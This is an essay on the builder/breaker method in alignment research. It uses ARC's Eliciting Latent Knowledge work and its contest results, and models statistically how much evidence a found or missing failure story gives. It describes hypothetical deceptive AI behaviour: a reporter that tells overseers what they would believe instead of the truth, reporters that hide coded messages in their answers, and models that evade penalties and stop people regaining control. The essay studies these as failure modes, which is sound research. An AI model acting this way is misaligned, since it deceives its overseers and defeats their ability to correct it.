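# Selection effects in the search for failure stories about AI alignment schemes

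## What do builders and breakers do, and how can their search mislead?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers want, including when the developers can't check the work themselves. Researchers propose schemes for this, most of which are ways of training a system. Experiments help determine whether a scheme would work, but they help less when the worry is about systems more capable than any that exist yet, so some researchers also review schemes on paper. A builder proposes a scheme and argues that it works, and a breaker looks for a case in which it fails. The builder and breaker may be two teams, or one researcher playing both roles.

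In such a review, the breaker either finds a way for the scheme to fail or doesn't. Neither outcome is enough to determine how far anyone should change their mind about the scheme. A sufficiently persistent breaker might come up with an objection to any scheme, good or bad, and a search that ends too soon will find nothing in either case. How far to change one's mind depends on how the search went, and on how often a search of that kind would have ended the same way for a scheme of the opposite quality.

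### The rules

The usual statement of the game comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. Their problem is how to get a trained model to report what it knows when people have no independent way of checking the answer. Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
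2. The breaker proposes a test case, meaning a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the model that training ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. This can mean asking for more details and finding an inconsistency in them, or arguing that training would produce the good model after all.

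If the builder's objection holds, the breaker returns to step 2 and tries another test case. If the objection fails, the builder returns to step 1 and proposes another strategy.

A breaker's scenario counts against a strategy only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and has the information to know that the answer is wrong. For example, a thief quickly swapping a diamond for a fake is a good test case. Replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline example of robbery, so it makes a poor test case.

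Neither the builder nor the breaker has to spell everything out. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician leaving a proof informal because they expect that a formal version exists. They treat it as a warning sign if a vague counterexample turns out to be hard to make precise. The builder may not dismiss a coherent scenario for being unlikely, since Christiano and colleagues want strategies that work even in the worst case.

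### One round: the SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building, full of sensors and actuators, that guards a diamond. The AI running it considers many possible sequences of actions. For each sequence, a component called the predictor works out what the camera would show afterwards. A second model, trained on people's judgments of such videos, then picks the sequences whose results look good.

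Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might end with a fake on the pedestal, or a camera that keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The predicted video would look fine in either case. But the predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation, and the builder wants to extract that information.

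The builder's first strategy is to give the predictor a second output, a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can supply correct answers only for simple plans, for instance when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. So the builder trains the reporter on those cases and hopes that it will also answer truthfully about complicated plans.

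The breaker then supplies a test case. Suppose the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of linked variables used to compute how probable each value is given the others. The people's net has a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's has one for what occupies each point in space. In this case, the builder hopes that training will produce a *direct translator*, a reporter that reads the facts off the predictor's variables and converts them into human terms. The breaker describes a *human simulator*, a reporter that computes what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and outputs that.

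The two reporters give identical answers on the training data, because the builder chose cases that people get right, so the training score can't separate them. If the people labelling the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces those mistakes. The difference appears only when the vault carries out a plan that would fool a person. Then the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that all is well. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains in plain language that such training doesn't reward telling the truth over telling the questioner what they believe is true.

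The breaker has shown only that the scheme could fail. Nobody trained a SmartVault and watched it fail, and Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters would be found by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network. Under their rules, a possible failure is enough. A builder might object at step 5 that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues answer that the scenario involves no contradiction or physical impossibility, and that they see no reason why a messier predictor would make an honest reporter easier to train.

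The builder next proposes that a trusted person operate the vault, do their best to fool the people watching, and then label the data, knowing what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has exploited them, and concludes that there was no tampering. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets training questions wrong, so the first counterexample no longer works. The breaker replies with a reporter that makes the best inferences possible with human concepts, and so in effect checks all hundred. It answers every training question correctly but fails once the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows. The report continues through several similar rounds.

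The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then opened the game to the public. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample described so far, so that a breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat it. ARC received 197 proposals over January and February 2022, and it gave out 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions worth $274,000 in total. Handling every known counterexample is a real achievement, but someone could still find a new one soon afterwards.

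### Failure stories and how they reach their audience

The ELK report applies a method that Paul Christiano had already set out for alignment research in general. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of "a plausible story about how it fails". He looks for failures in which the AI is "egregiously misaligned", by which he means that it strategically deceives the people responsible for it and resists their attempts to correct its behaviour, not that it is merely unhelpful or clumsy.

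A *failure story* describes a sequence of events, consistent with what is known, in which a scheme leads to a bad outcome. One such story centers on the human simulator. The standard for accepting a story is low. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a story is compelling enough to send him back to designing algorithms, Christiano replied that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible".

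With a bar that low, some bad stories will pass. A *spurious story* is a failure story that sounds plausible but would stop being plausible once its details were filled in. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it answers "banana". In outline this resembles the human simulator, since both do perfectly on training data from before 2022 and badly afterwards. Christiano and colleagues set it aside because they expect realistic regularisation, meaning the usual ways of steering training away from needlessly complicated solutions, to deal with it. The trouble comes from spurious stories that are harder to recognise.

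How a story was found matters because of *selection effects*, distortions that arise when what people see depends on how somebody looked for it. Suppose a restaurant has five glowing reviews taped to its window, and that a good restaurant pleases nine diners in ten while a poor one pleases three in ten. If five diners chosen at random were all pleased, that would be strong evidence that the food is good, because the chance of this is about 0.59 (0.9⁵) at the good restaurant and about 0.0024 at the poor one. But the owner chose these five. After two hundred diners, even the poor restaurant has pleased dozens, so it can fill its window as easily as the good one. A passer-by should therefore learn almost nothing from the display, although each review may be genuine.

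The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. For an alignment scheme it is

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the scheme is flawed) ÷ P(observation, if the scheme is sound).

We update on an observation by multiplying the odds that the scheme is flawed by this ratio. A ratio well above 1 is evidence against the scheme, a ratio well below 1 is evidence for it, and a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds. For the restaurant, the ratio compares "poor" with "good" instead of "flawed" with "sound". Five happy diners chosen at random give a ratio of 1/243, so the odds that the restaurant is poor fall by a factor of 243. Five reviews that the owner chose give a ratio of about 1.

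The same arithmetic applies to a breaker's report. Its readers see the story that worked, but they usually don't see how many attempts came before it, or whether the breaker would have searched for another month if that story had failed too. Without some idea of that, they can't estimate the fraction's denominator, which is the chance that the same search would have produced a story against a sound scheme.

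### Two ways to go wrong

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that the game is best understood as cooperative. Both players want plans that avoid catastrophe, and each is mainly responsible for avoiding a different kind of error. The natural reading is that the breaker keeps the pair from accepting a flawed scheme, while the builder keeps them from discarding a sound one. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that either player can be too zealous in their role or not zealous enough.

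A breaker errs by searching until a failure story turns up and then presenting it as if the search had been short. If that much effort would have yielded a story against almost any scheme, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a builder and breaker who treat the story as decisive will reject sound schemes along with flawed ones. A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* made the related complaint that the game encourages researchers to condition on one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In the commenter's example, developers reward an agent for approaching a diamond, and a breaker points out that the agent might learn to model the feedback process and pursue good feedback for its own sake. Researchers then conclude that basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) won't work, when they could have measured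 which training conditions would lead the agent to learn this.

Demski answered that the rules already let the builder argue this way. He thought the commenter might have noticed a bias toward treating counterexamples as knockdown arguments, and suspected that the fault would lie more in how he applied the method than in the method itself. He may well be right, but a bias in the players is enough to make the evidence unreliable, because the outcomes people have to interpret come from the game as it is actually played.

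The builder's typical mistake is to stop looking once nothing has turned up. The observer in the vault shows how little evidence such a search can provide. If the observer checks three ideas out of a hundred, all equally likely to come to mind, there is a 3 per cent chance that they include the vulnerability the operator exploited. The observer will therefore report "no tampering found" 97 per cent of the time when there was tampering. If we assume the observer always reports this when there was no tampering, the likelihood ratio is 0.97. An honest observer who has carefully checked three things and found no problem has learned almost nothing, but may well feel reassured.

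### "No story exists" and "nobody can think of one"

Christiano and colleagues aim for a training strategy for which they can't think of any counterexamples, "despite trying hard". *My research methodology* describes a similar aim, and gives a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looks as though it works, in the sense that nobody can come up with a plausible story of egregious misalignment. One commenter on the post noted that being unable to *think of* a plausible failure is a weaker standard than there not being one. Whether a scheme meets the weaker standard depends partly on who is looking for failures, so the answer can change overnight even if the scheme doesn't.

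Christiano replied that such distinctions don't matter until there is an algorithm for which nobody can think of a failure story, which he felt was a long way off. At that point, he wrote, the game "kind of flips around", and the task is to explain why nobody could find a failure story. A successful explanation might give a strong argument for security. Otherwise, work has to continue on one side or the other. This is reasonable advice for someone whose algorithms all still have known failures. It is less helpful to someone reading the result of a particular review, who has to ask why no failure story was found whenever the breaker fails to find one.

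A different commenter wrote the game out as a piece of logic, and this makes it easier to see where the two errors enter. The builder wants to show that there is a proposal *x* such that, for every plausible world *y*, *x* is safe in *y*. Checking all the worlds directly is hopeless, so one proceeds by turns:

1. Pick a proposal *x*, and start an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a world *y* in which *x* is unsafe. If there is none, stop. Otherwise add *y* to the list.
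3. Find a new *x* that is safe in every world on the list, and return to step 2.

ARC's contest rule corresponds to step 3, with the published counterexamples as the list. The commenter points out that programming-language researchers use the same procedure to construct and analyse programs. In a fully formal setting, a computer can carry out step 2 so that both possible results are trustworthy. If it returns a *y*, anyone can verify that *x* fails there, and if a complete search finds no such *y*, none exists.

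Human breakers offer neither guarantee. They may return a world that couldn't exist, in which case the story is spurious and the builder has abandoned *x* for nothing. They may also return no world simply because they ran out of ideas.

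## Will a determined search always find a plausible-sounding story?

In the comments under *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah told Paul Christiano he worried that a breaker could come up with a failure story against any scheme, good or bad. By the end of the exchange they agreed on almost everything, but Shah still doubted he could identify which stories Christiano would count.

### A story that fits every scheme

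Shah thought the basic reason to worry was that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns, or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. A breaker could give that reply to every proposal. Christiano objected that this isn't quite a story yet, because a story has to end with something bad happening. But he accepted that a breaker could start from the trivial story "Your algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened" and then try to work out whether it is plausible.

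Shah responded with a template that does end badly:

1. Developers use an algorithm A to train a model M to do some task X.
2. While designing A, they fail to consider a circumstance C.
3. M learns a heuristic H, which works in all the circumstances they did consider but fails in C.
4. C happens in the real world, and M does something unsafe.

Shah thought that some C would always exist because designers, even with help from AI systems, have limited time and intelligence. They would overlook some plausible circumstances and leave the model's constraints untested there. A proof that the constraints hold in every circumstance would block the template, but Shah thought such a proof was close to impossible. He compared the model to a person who thinks well in familiar domains but has to learn afresh when faced with protein folding or a pandemic.

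He didn't claim that the story was probable. He also admitted that he usually couldn't say what C and H were, since designers with good AI assistance could think of anything he could. That admission matters because the template fits every scheme by leaving C blank. Once a breaker names a particular C, the builder can check whether the scheme fails there, and sometimes it won't.

Outside AI, a critic could say of any new computer chip that it will get some division wrong, because its designers can't have tested every pair of numbers. In 1994 this turned out to be true of Intel's Pentium processor, which gave slightly wrong answers to a few rare divisions because a lookup table inside the chip lacked some entries. But the critic could have made the same prediction about chips that divided correctly. Only a critic of the Pentium could have pointed to the missing entries. Shah's template resembles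 the general prediction, because a breaker can offer it whether or not it is true.

### When has the breaker given enough detail?

Christiano answered that he starts from much the same place as Shah's template, then tries to say what about H and C would lead the model to kill people. He considers a story plausible only if there is a plausible way to fill in all its details, so he makes it more and more concrete and looks for problems.

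He usually starts by saying what kind of model the training produced. It has to behave well on the training data but plausibly do something terrible elsewhere. He then challenges his own story by looking for a different model that does even better on the training data, or that training would find more easily. If there is one, training probably wouldn't have produced the bad model, which weakens the story. If he can't find one, he adds more details. He backtracks when the details contradict each other, and goes back to designing algorithms when he feels fairly sure that the remaining details could be consistent with everything he knows.

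Christiano can't fill in every detail of a failure story, because a model may have a billion parameters and nobody has time to specify each one. He therefore lets himself ask for more detail in any direction he likes, but only a bounded number of times, after which he has to admit that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed with Shah that this takes discretion.

Shah replied that this was the part he couldn't reproduce. Christiano had some way of ruling out the template while accepting the stories he used, and Shah didn't know what it was. Shah added that he was describing his own ability, not judging the method. But this matters to anyone interpreting a breaker's report. A story that would fail at the tenth question will pass if the breaker stops at the fifth, and the report may not include the number of questions asked.

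One of Christiano's own examples shows how a little effort can turn up a failure story. Imitative generalisation is a scheme that restricts training to models of the world that people can understand. It is meant to let a person using such a model predict what a camera will show and notice if someone has hacked it. In Christiano's story against the scheme, the AI models the world as atoms and predicts the footage directly from the simulated atoms. Facts about how atoms make up diamonds and cameras would lengthen the model without improving its predictions, so training leaves them out, and the person can't tell whether the camera is working.

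Christiano found this story inconsistent because the computer is part of the world the AI has to simulate, and it can't run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself. He changed the story so that the AI reasons about some things in a rough, high-level way, but still in terms that are more fine-grained than people's or alien to them. This brought back the original difficulty, and after more thought he judged that the failure could probably happen.

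The example can't settle whether the difficulty was real and the atoms were just a clumsy way to express it, or whether a breaker who repairs every refuted story will always have one that nobody has refuted yet. Christiano acknowledged that further refinement might reveal more contradictions.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of egregious misalignment. That chance would be zero if a determined search could always find a story that met his standard. He knew that many people thought the task was impossible because they believed any algorithm must be egregiously misaligned under some conditions. He based his answer on what he called a "soup of optimistic intuitions". The problem had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either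 solve a problem or find out why they can't. He was also encouraged that modern machine learning relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales.

These are reasons to think that a good scheme exists, but they have little bearing on how a breaker would treat it. Christiano even listed the vagueness of "plausible story" as a reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems. So the guess is weak evidence, and mainly shows that someone with long experience of breaking schemes, including his own, didn't consider his standard impossible to meet.

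The remaining 50–75% is harder to interpret. People might fail to find such a strategy because every scheme has a real flaw, because a sound one exists but nobody thinks of it, or because the standard for a failure story is so low that breakers reject sound schemes too. Only in the last case would always finding a story be a defect of the search, and Christiano didn't say how much of the probability he assigned to that case.

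He also remarked that failure stories get easier to tell as an algorithm becomes more concrete. When he can't think of a story against some class of algorithms, he fills in more of the algorithm and tries again. This is consistent with the idea that detail weeds out bad stories, because here the builder supplies the detail. "Train the model to be honest" is hard to break because the builder can answer any objection by promising that the finished version will handle it. Once the builder commits to a training set and a scoring rule, the breaker can ask which models would score well and look for a bad one among them. The lack of a failure story against a vague scheme is therefore only weak evidence that it works, and a strategy that fulfilled Christiano's hope would have to keep withstanding such stories as its builder made it precise.

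### What happened to 197 proposals

The closest thing to a large trial of this question is the 2022 contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in which the public proposed strategies and ARC looked for counterexamples. In a first batch, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded 8 of those people a total of $70,000. *ELK prize results*, published in March 2022, sorts about 90 per cent of all 197 entries into a modest number of families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. The prizewinning strategies also had counterexamples.

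The table gives six of the families, with the predictor and the reporter playing the same parts as in the SmartVault.

| Builder's idea | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening | The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed and picks some world that fits the video |
| Penalise reporters that would help another model predict what people believe | The reporter is a human simulator so scrambled that no other model can make use of its parts |
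| Reward answers that a second AI finds useful | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the world changes a little | The predictor stores the world as sentences, so that inserting "not" is a tiny change internally and a large one in reality |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressor works out what a person would believe and encodes only that |
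| Train a series of reporters for stronger and stronger predictors | The predictor acquires a second way of predicting, and the reporter handles the new part by human simulation |

These counterexamples have a lot in common. The Alignment Research Center's contest announcement had described a very general strategy for the breaker, called "get what you train for". Whatever quantity the builder trains a model to minimise, the breaker imagines a model that chooses its outputs to minimise exactly that. The breaker could also assume that human simulation is simpler and faster than honest translation, by any margin the breaker likes. A human simulator with a random seed or a scrambler attached is then still simpler and faster than a direct translator, so training still favours it.

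With these assumptions, a breaker can counter many new penalties by adding one more part to the human simulator. This method is close to being a template itself, although it is far more informative than Shah's because it specifies both H (answering as a person would, with some modification) and C (any tampering that people can't detect). But because many of the counterexamples rely on it, the defeat of 197 proposals is much weaker evidence than 197 independent defeats would be. If honest translation turned out to be easy for real networks, many of the counterexamples would fail together.

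Not every counterexample was easy to find. Builders who proposed rewarding useful answers found ways to block simple codes, for instance by removing variation in phrasing and requiring answers to be consistent. The reporter would then have to encode its message in the choice of a whole plausible world. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wasn't sure that this could be done efficiently, called the idea that it could "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption", and awarded prizes to those proposals. ARC had similar doubts about the counterexample to compression. The most naive version requires enumerating every possible world, and ARC expected that in practice the best compressor would translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

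So ARC kept finding objections, but it had to assume more as the proposals improved. It also had an advantage, because it had already considered the approaches in most of the submissions. Since nobody knows whether any of the 197 proposals was sound, we can't learn from the contest how often ARC would have found a counterexample to a sound one.

### The problem since 2022

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one large class of ELK schemes always has a failure story. The paper describes training with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs showing how facts about the world, a model's decisions and its training score affect one another. It calls a model honest if the model gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The evaluator can score answers only against its own best guess about the truth. A model that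 learns to report that guess is an *evaluation simulator*, which is the same as ARC's human simulator except that the evaluator need not be human.

They give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. Both get a perfect score on those labels, but they give different answers when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

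Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the model can learn their pattern, then every model that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would under some other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The second result applies to any training strategy that chooses between models only by how well they do in training.

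This fills both blanks in Shah's template, with H as answering the way the evaluator would and C as any condition in which the evaluator is wrong. However, the conclusion follows almost directly from the premise that training doesn't favour any perfect scorer over another. If one of them is dishonest, training may produce it. The theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is. It also doesn't cover strategies that favour honest models by looking at their internal structure, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already suspected in 2022 that a solution would need to do that. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the mismatch behind ARC's counterexamples. They don't offer a solution.

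Builders are still working on the distinction between the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) presents a method that trains a language model with oversight of varying, labelled quality, then asks for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would want. This resembles a family of contest entries that trained on the judgments of increasingly careful overseers, each labelled with its place in the series. The Alignment Research Center had replied that the model might learn how developers produced the data for each label, and then behave badly when given a label for which they could never have produced data. That objection seems to apply to the newer method in theory, though only experiments could show whether a language model would actually fail in this way.

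The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that ARC has reorganised its work around understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. A later account by one of its researchers, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, discusses mechanistic anomaly detection, a way to notice when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, which ARC once considered its most promising route to ELK. The researcher writes that it is mostly on the back burner, that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. A breaker can't do much with a scheme this undefined, for the reason Christiano gave about vague algorithms.

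Christiano is more guarded now as well. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals at about 10%. This isn't a revision of the 25–50% figure, because the goals are different and ARC would have to reach them before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. The post also shows that someone can find a failure story plausible and still expect it not to happen. Christiano describes how current methods could fail: developers penalise bad behaviour, and models learn to avoid the penalties and eventually prevent people from noticing the behaviour or regaining control. He clearly finds this plausible, yet he puts the chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%.

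### Why a story seems likely once someone has told it

Readers may find it hard to separate plausibility from probability. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, Ross, Lepper, Strack and colleagues (1977) gave people clinical case histories and asked them to explain an event later in the patient's life, such as a suicide. The researchers then told participants that the event was hypothetical and that nobody knew what had happened to the patient. Participants still judged the event they had explained to be more likely than other participants did, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical.

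Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who had imagined a Ford victory. In a review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler proposed that people have to assume temporarily that something is true in order to explain it, and that this assumption then affects how they see the problem, how they interpret the evidence and what further evidence they look for.

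A breaker's job is to assume that a scheme fails and work out how. After a week of this, they may well be more confident that it fails than their evidence warrants. A reader who works through the finished story does a shorter version of the same exercise.

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The suspension happens whenever both events happen,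 so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the second group's average was more than three times as high, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

Each analyst in that experiment saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. But people can make the same error even when they see both statements. In the best-known experiment from the same work, 142 students read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and compared two statements about her. Eighty-five per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

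This creates a problem for Christiano's test, which asks the breaker to add detail. If each step of a story independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a three-step story has a 73 per cent chance of being right throughout, and a ten-step story has a 35 per cent chance. The longer story may still be more convincing. The detail is useful, though, because each step could have revealed a contradiction. Readers should give the story credit for surviving that scrutiny, but not for being vivid. The 35 per cent is also only the chance of this exact sequence, and the scheme could fail in other ways.

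Explaining a second outcome is a fairly easy remedy. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports three experiments in which participants explained either one hypothetical outcome of an event or two, and explaining the second reduced the bias toward the first. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first, but participants had to find it plausible. Christiano does something like this when he looks for a different model that training would find more easily, and so does a builder who describes in detail how the scheme would succeed. None of these experiments involved alignment researchers, who may be better than most people at distrusting a good story, but the professional forecasters weren't immune to one.

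### Where a false story can hide

If a scheme is sound, every story in which it fails must contain a false statement. In a story as short as Shah's template, the false statement is that some unnamed C exists, which nobody can check. So a determined search will always find some story if the standard of detail is low enough. As the breaker fills in the story, the false statement has to become more specific, and someone who knows the subject is more likely to recognise it. Christiano recognised one when he noticed that the computer would have to simulate itself.

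There is no good reason to believe that a breaker can always produce a story that detailed, and ARC's need for extra assumptions is some evidence against it. But how well requiring detail protects against false stories depends on how much the reviewers know. Engineers can read every entry in a chip's lookup table, but nobody can yet look inside a model more capable than any that exists, so a false claim about how it represents the world may not contradict anything known. Even if a scheme for training such a model is sound, a persistent breaker could quite possibly write a failure story of several pages that no reviewer can refute. It would be much harder to specify a particular bad model and training set, and then show by calculation that training favors that model over the good one.

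## How much evidence is it that a search found a story?

Suppose some spurious stories do get past the reviewers. The longer a search goes on, the more likely it is to find a story, whether the scheme is sound or flawed, but the probability rises at different rates in the two cases. A small model shows how this affects the strength of the evidence.

### A model of the search

The *search effort*, *n*, is the number of separate, serious attempts the breaker makes to find a failure story. Each attempt has a chance *f* of producing a spurious story that reviewers accept. If the scheme is flawed, each attempt also has a chance *g* of producing a story about a real flaw.

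A sound scheme comes through one attempt without a story with probability 1 − f, and through all n attempts with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A flawed scheme comes through only if neither kind of story appears in any attempt, which has probability (1 − f)ⁿ(1 − g)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio for "the breaker found a story" is therefore

[1 − (1 − f)ⁿ(1 − g)ⁿ] ÷ [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ].

If the breaker found nothing, (1 − f)ⁿ cancels and the ratio is just (1 − g)ⁿ.

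The table uses f = 0.05 and g = 0.10. These values are only illustrative.

| Attempts | Chance of a story if the scheme is sound | Chance of a story if it is flawed | Ratio if the breaker found a story | Ratio if the breaker found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14.5% | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 40% | 79% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 64% | 96% | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.9% | 1.08 | 0.005 |

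A story found in a single attempt nearly triples the odds that the scheme is flawed. A story found in ten attempts only doubles them. With fifty attempts, a story raises the odds by just 8 per cent, because the breaker would also have found one against 92 per cent of sound schemes. A reader who initially put the probability of a flaw at 50 per cent would raise it to 74 per cent if the search took one attempt, but only to 52 per cent if it took fifty.

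The longer a search goes on without finding a story, the stronger the evidence that the scheme is sound. If ten attempts find nothing, the same reader's probability that the scheme is flawed should drop from 50 to 26 per cent, and if fifty find nothing, to about half a per cent. But if f is as high as 5 per cent, fifty attempts will find nothing only 8 per cent of the time even when the scheme is sound, because some will produce spurious stories. A search that long will nearly always find a story, so finding one is little evidence of a flaw.

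The ratio depends heavily on the false-alarm rate f. If reviewers were strict enough to bring f down to 1 per cent without losing any real flaws, the ratio would rise from 2.0 to 7.2 for a story from a ten-attempt search, and from 1.08 to 2.5 for a story from a fifty-attempt search.

Medical research has a similar problem when many teams study the same question. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derived a formula with the same structure as the one above. In his example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which really affect the risk of schizophrenia. A study has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real association and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a false one. If a single team studies a variant and reports an association, the variant becomes about twelve times as likely to be one of the ten. If ten teams study it and we know only that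 at least one reported an association, the formula gives a factor of about 2.5. (The paper prints 1.5, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that Ioannidis's model "severely diminishes the evidential value of studies". A similar objection applies to the model here, which records only whether there was a story and so gives a vague paragraph the same weight as a worked calculation. The ratios in the table are for a reader who knows that a story exists but nothing about its quality.

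### What silence can't rule out

The *detection power* of a search is the chance that it would find a real flaw if there were one. In the model, it is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ, or 65 per cent for ten attempts. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is one minus the detection power, as it was for the observer in the vault.

In the table, detection power can get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, which assumes that these breakers could find every flaw. They may be unable to find some. A flaw like the SmartVault's transistor exploit depends on a fact that no person knows, so g is zero for every human breaker, however many attempts they make.

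Suppose that 30 per cent of flawed schemes have only flaws that these searchers can't see. The ratio for silence is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ. After ten attempts it is 0.54 instead of 0.35. After fifty it is 0.304 instead of 0.005, and it never falls below 0.3. A reader who started with a 50 per cent probability that the scheme is flawed therefore can't get below 23 per cent, however long the search continues.

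The first twenty attempts bring the ratio down from 1 to 0.385, and all later attempts can only lower it to 0.3. After the first twenty, bringing in breakers who might see what the first group can't would help more than further attempts by the same group. The 30 per cent is invented, and the real share of flaws left unfound is hard to estimate. But anyone who relies on silence is assuming some value for that share, which is zero if they use the plain (1 − g)ⁿ.

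### When the story turned up

So far the reader knows only that a story turned up somewhere among n attempts. If they also learn that the first one came at attempt *k*, they can do better. The k − 1 silent attempts before it each multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.9, and the story itself multiplies them by 2.9. The ratio is therefore

2.9 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹.

This ratio is 2.9 for a story found at the first attempt and 1.9 for one found at the fifth. At the eleventh it is 1.01, because the evidence from the ten attempts that found nothing nearly cancels the evidence from the story. From the twelfth attempt on, the ratio is below 1, and by the twentieth it is 0.39. A reader who hears that a breaker needed twenty attempts to find a story should therefore think better of the scheme than before the search began.

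A story found on the twentieth attempt nearly triples the odds that the scheme is flawed, but nineteen attempts without one had already made those odds low. In the model, 79 per cent of flawed schemes yield a story within ten attempts, compared with 40 per cent of sound ones. A scheme that lasts through nineteen attempts is therefore probably sound, and one story isn't enough to outweigh that evidence.

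The same thing happens with the ten schizophrenia teams. Learning that *at least* one of them reported an association raises the odds that it is real by a factor of 2.5, but learning that *exactly* one did lowers the odds by a factor of 200, because the other nine teams would almost never all have missed a real association.

Once the reader knows k, it doesn't matter how many attempts the breaker was prepared to make. A story found on the third attempt is the same evidence whether the breaker would have given up after five attempts or five hundred. The breaker's persistence does matter to readers who know only that a story exists, because they have to average over all the attempts on which it might have been found.

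The claim that a late story favours the scheme needs several assumptions, and real reviews may violate any of them.

- **The attempts are independent and equally good.** A breaker may spend the first ten attempts learning how the scheme works, with no real chance of finding a flaw. Silence during that time means nothing. A story at the twelfth attempt is then only the second serious result, and its ratio is 2.6 instead of 0.91.
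- **The reader knows f.** Suppose that this breaker's false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 9 per cent. Eleven silent attempts suggest that the breaker is one of the careful ones, so their eventual story deserves more trust. The ratio at the twelfth attempt comes to 1.24, which counts against the scheme.
- **The reader knows g, and it applies to every flaw.** If 30 per cent of flawed schemes have only invisible flaws, the ratio still drops below 1 at the twelfth attempt, but it can't go below 0.3 however late the story comes.

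This also assumes that the reader can't judge the story's content. Someone who reads the story and finds that it works should hardly care that it came late in the search. I therefore trust the claim that later stories are weaker evidence much more than the point at which the ratio crosses 1.

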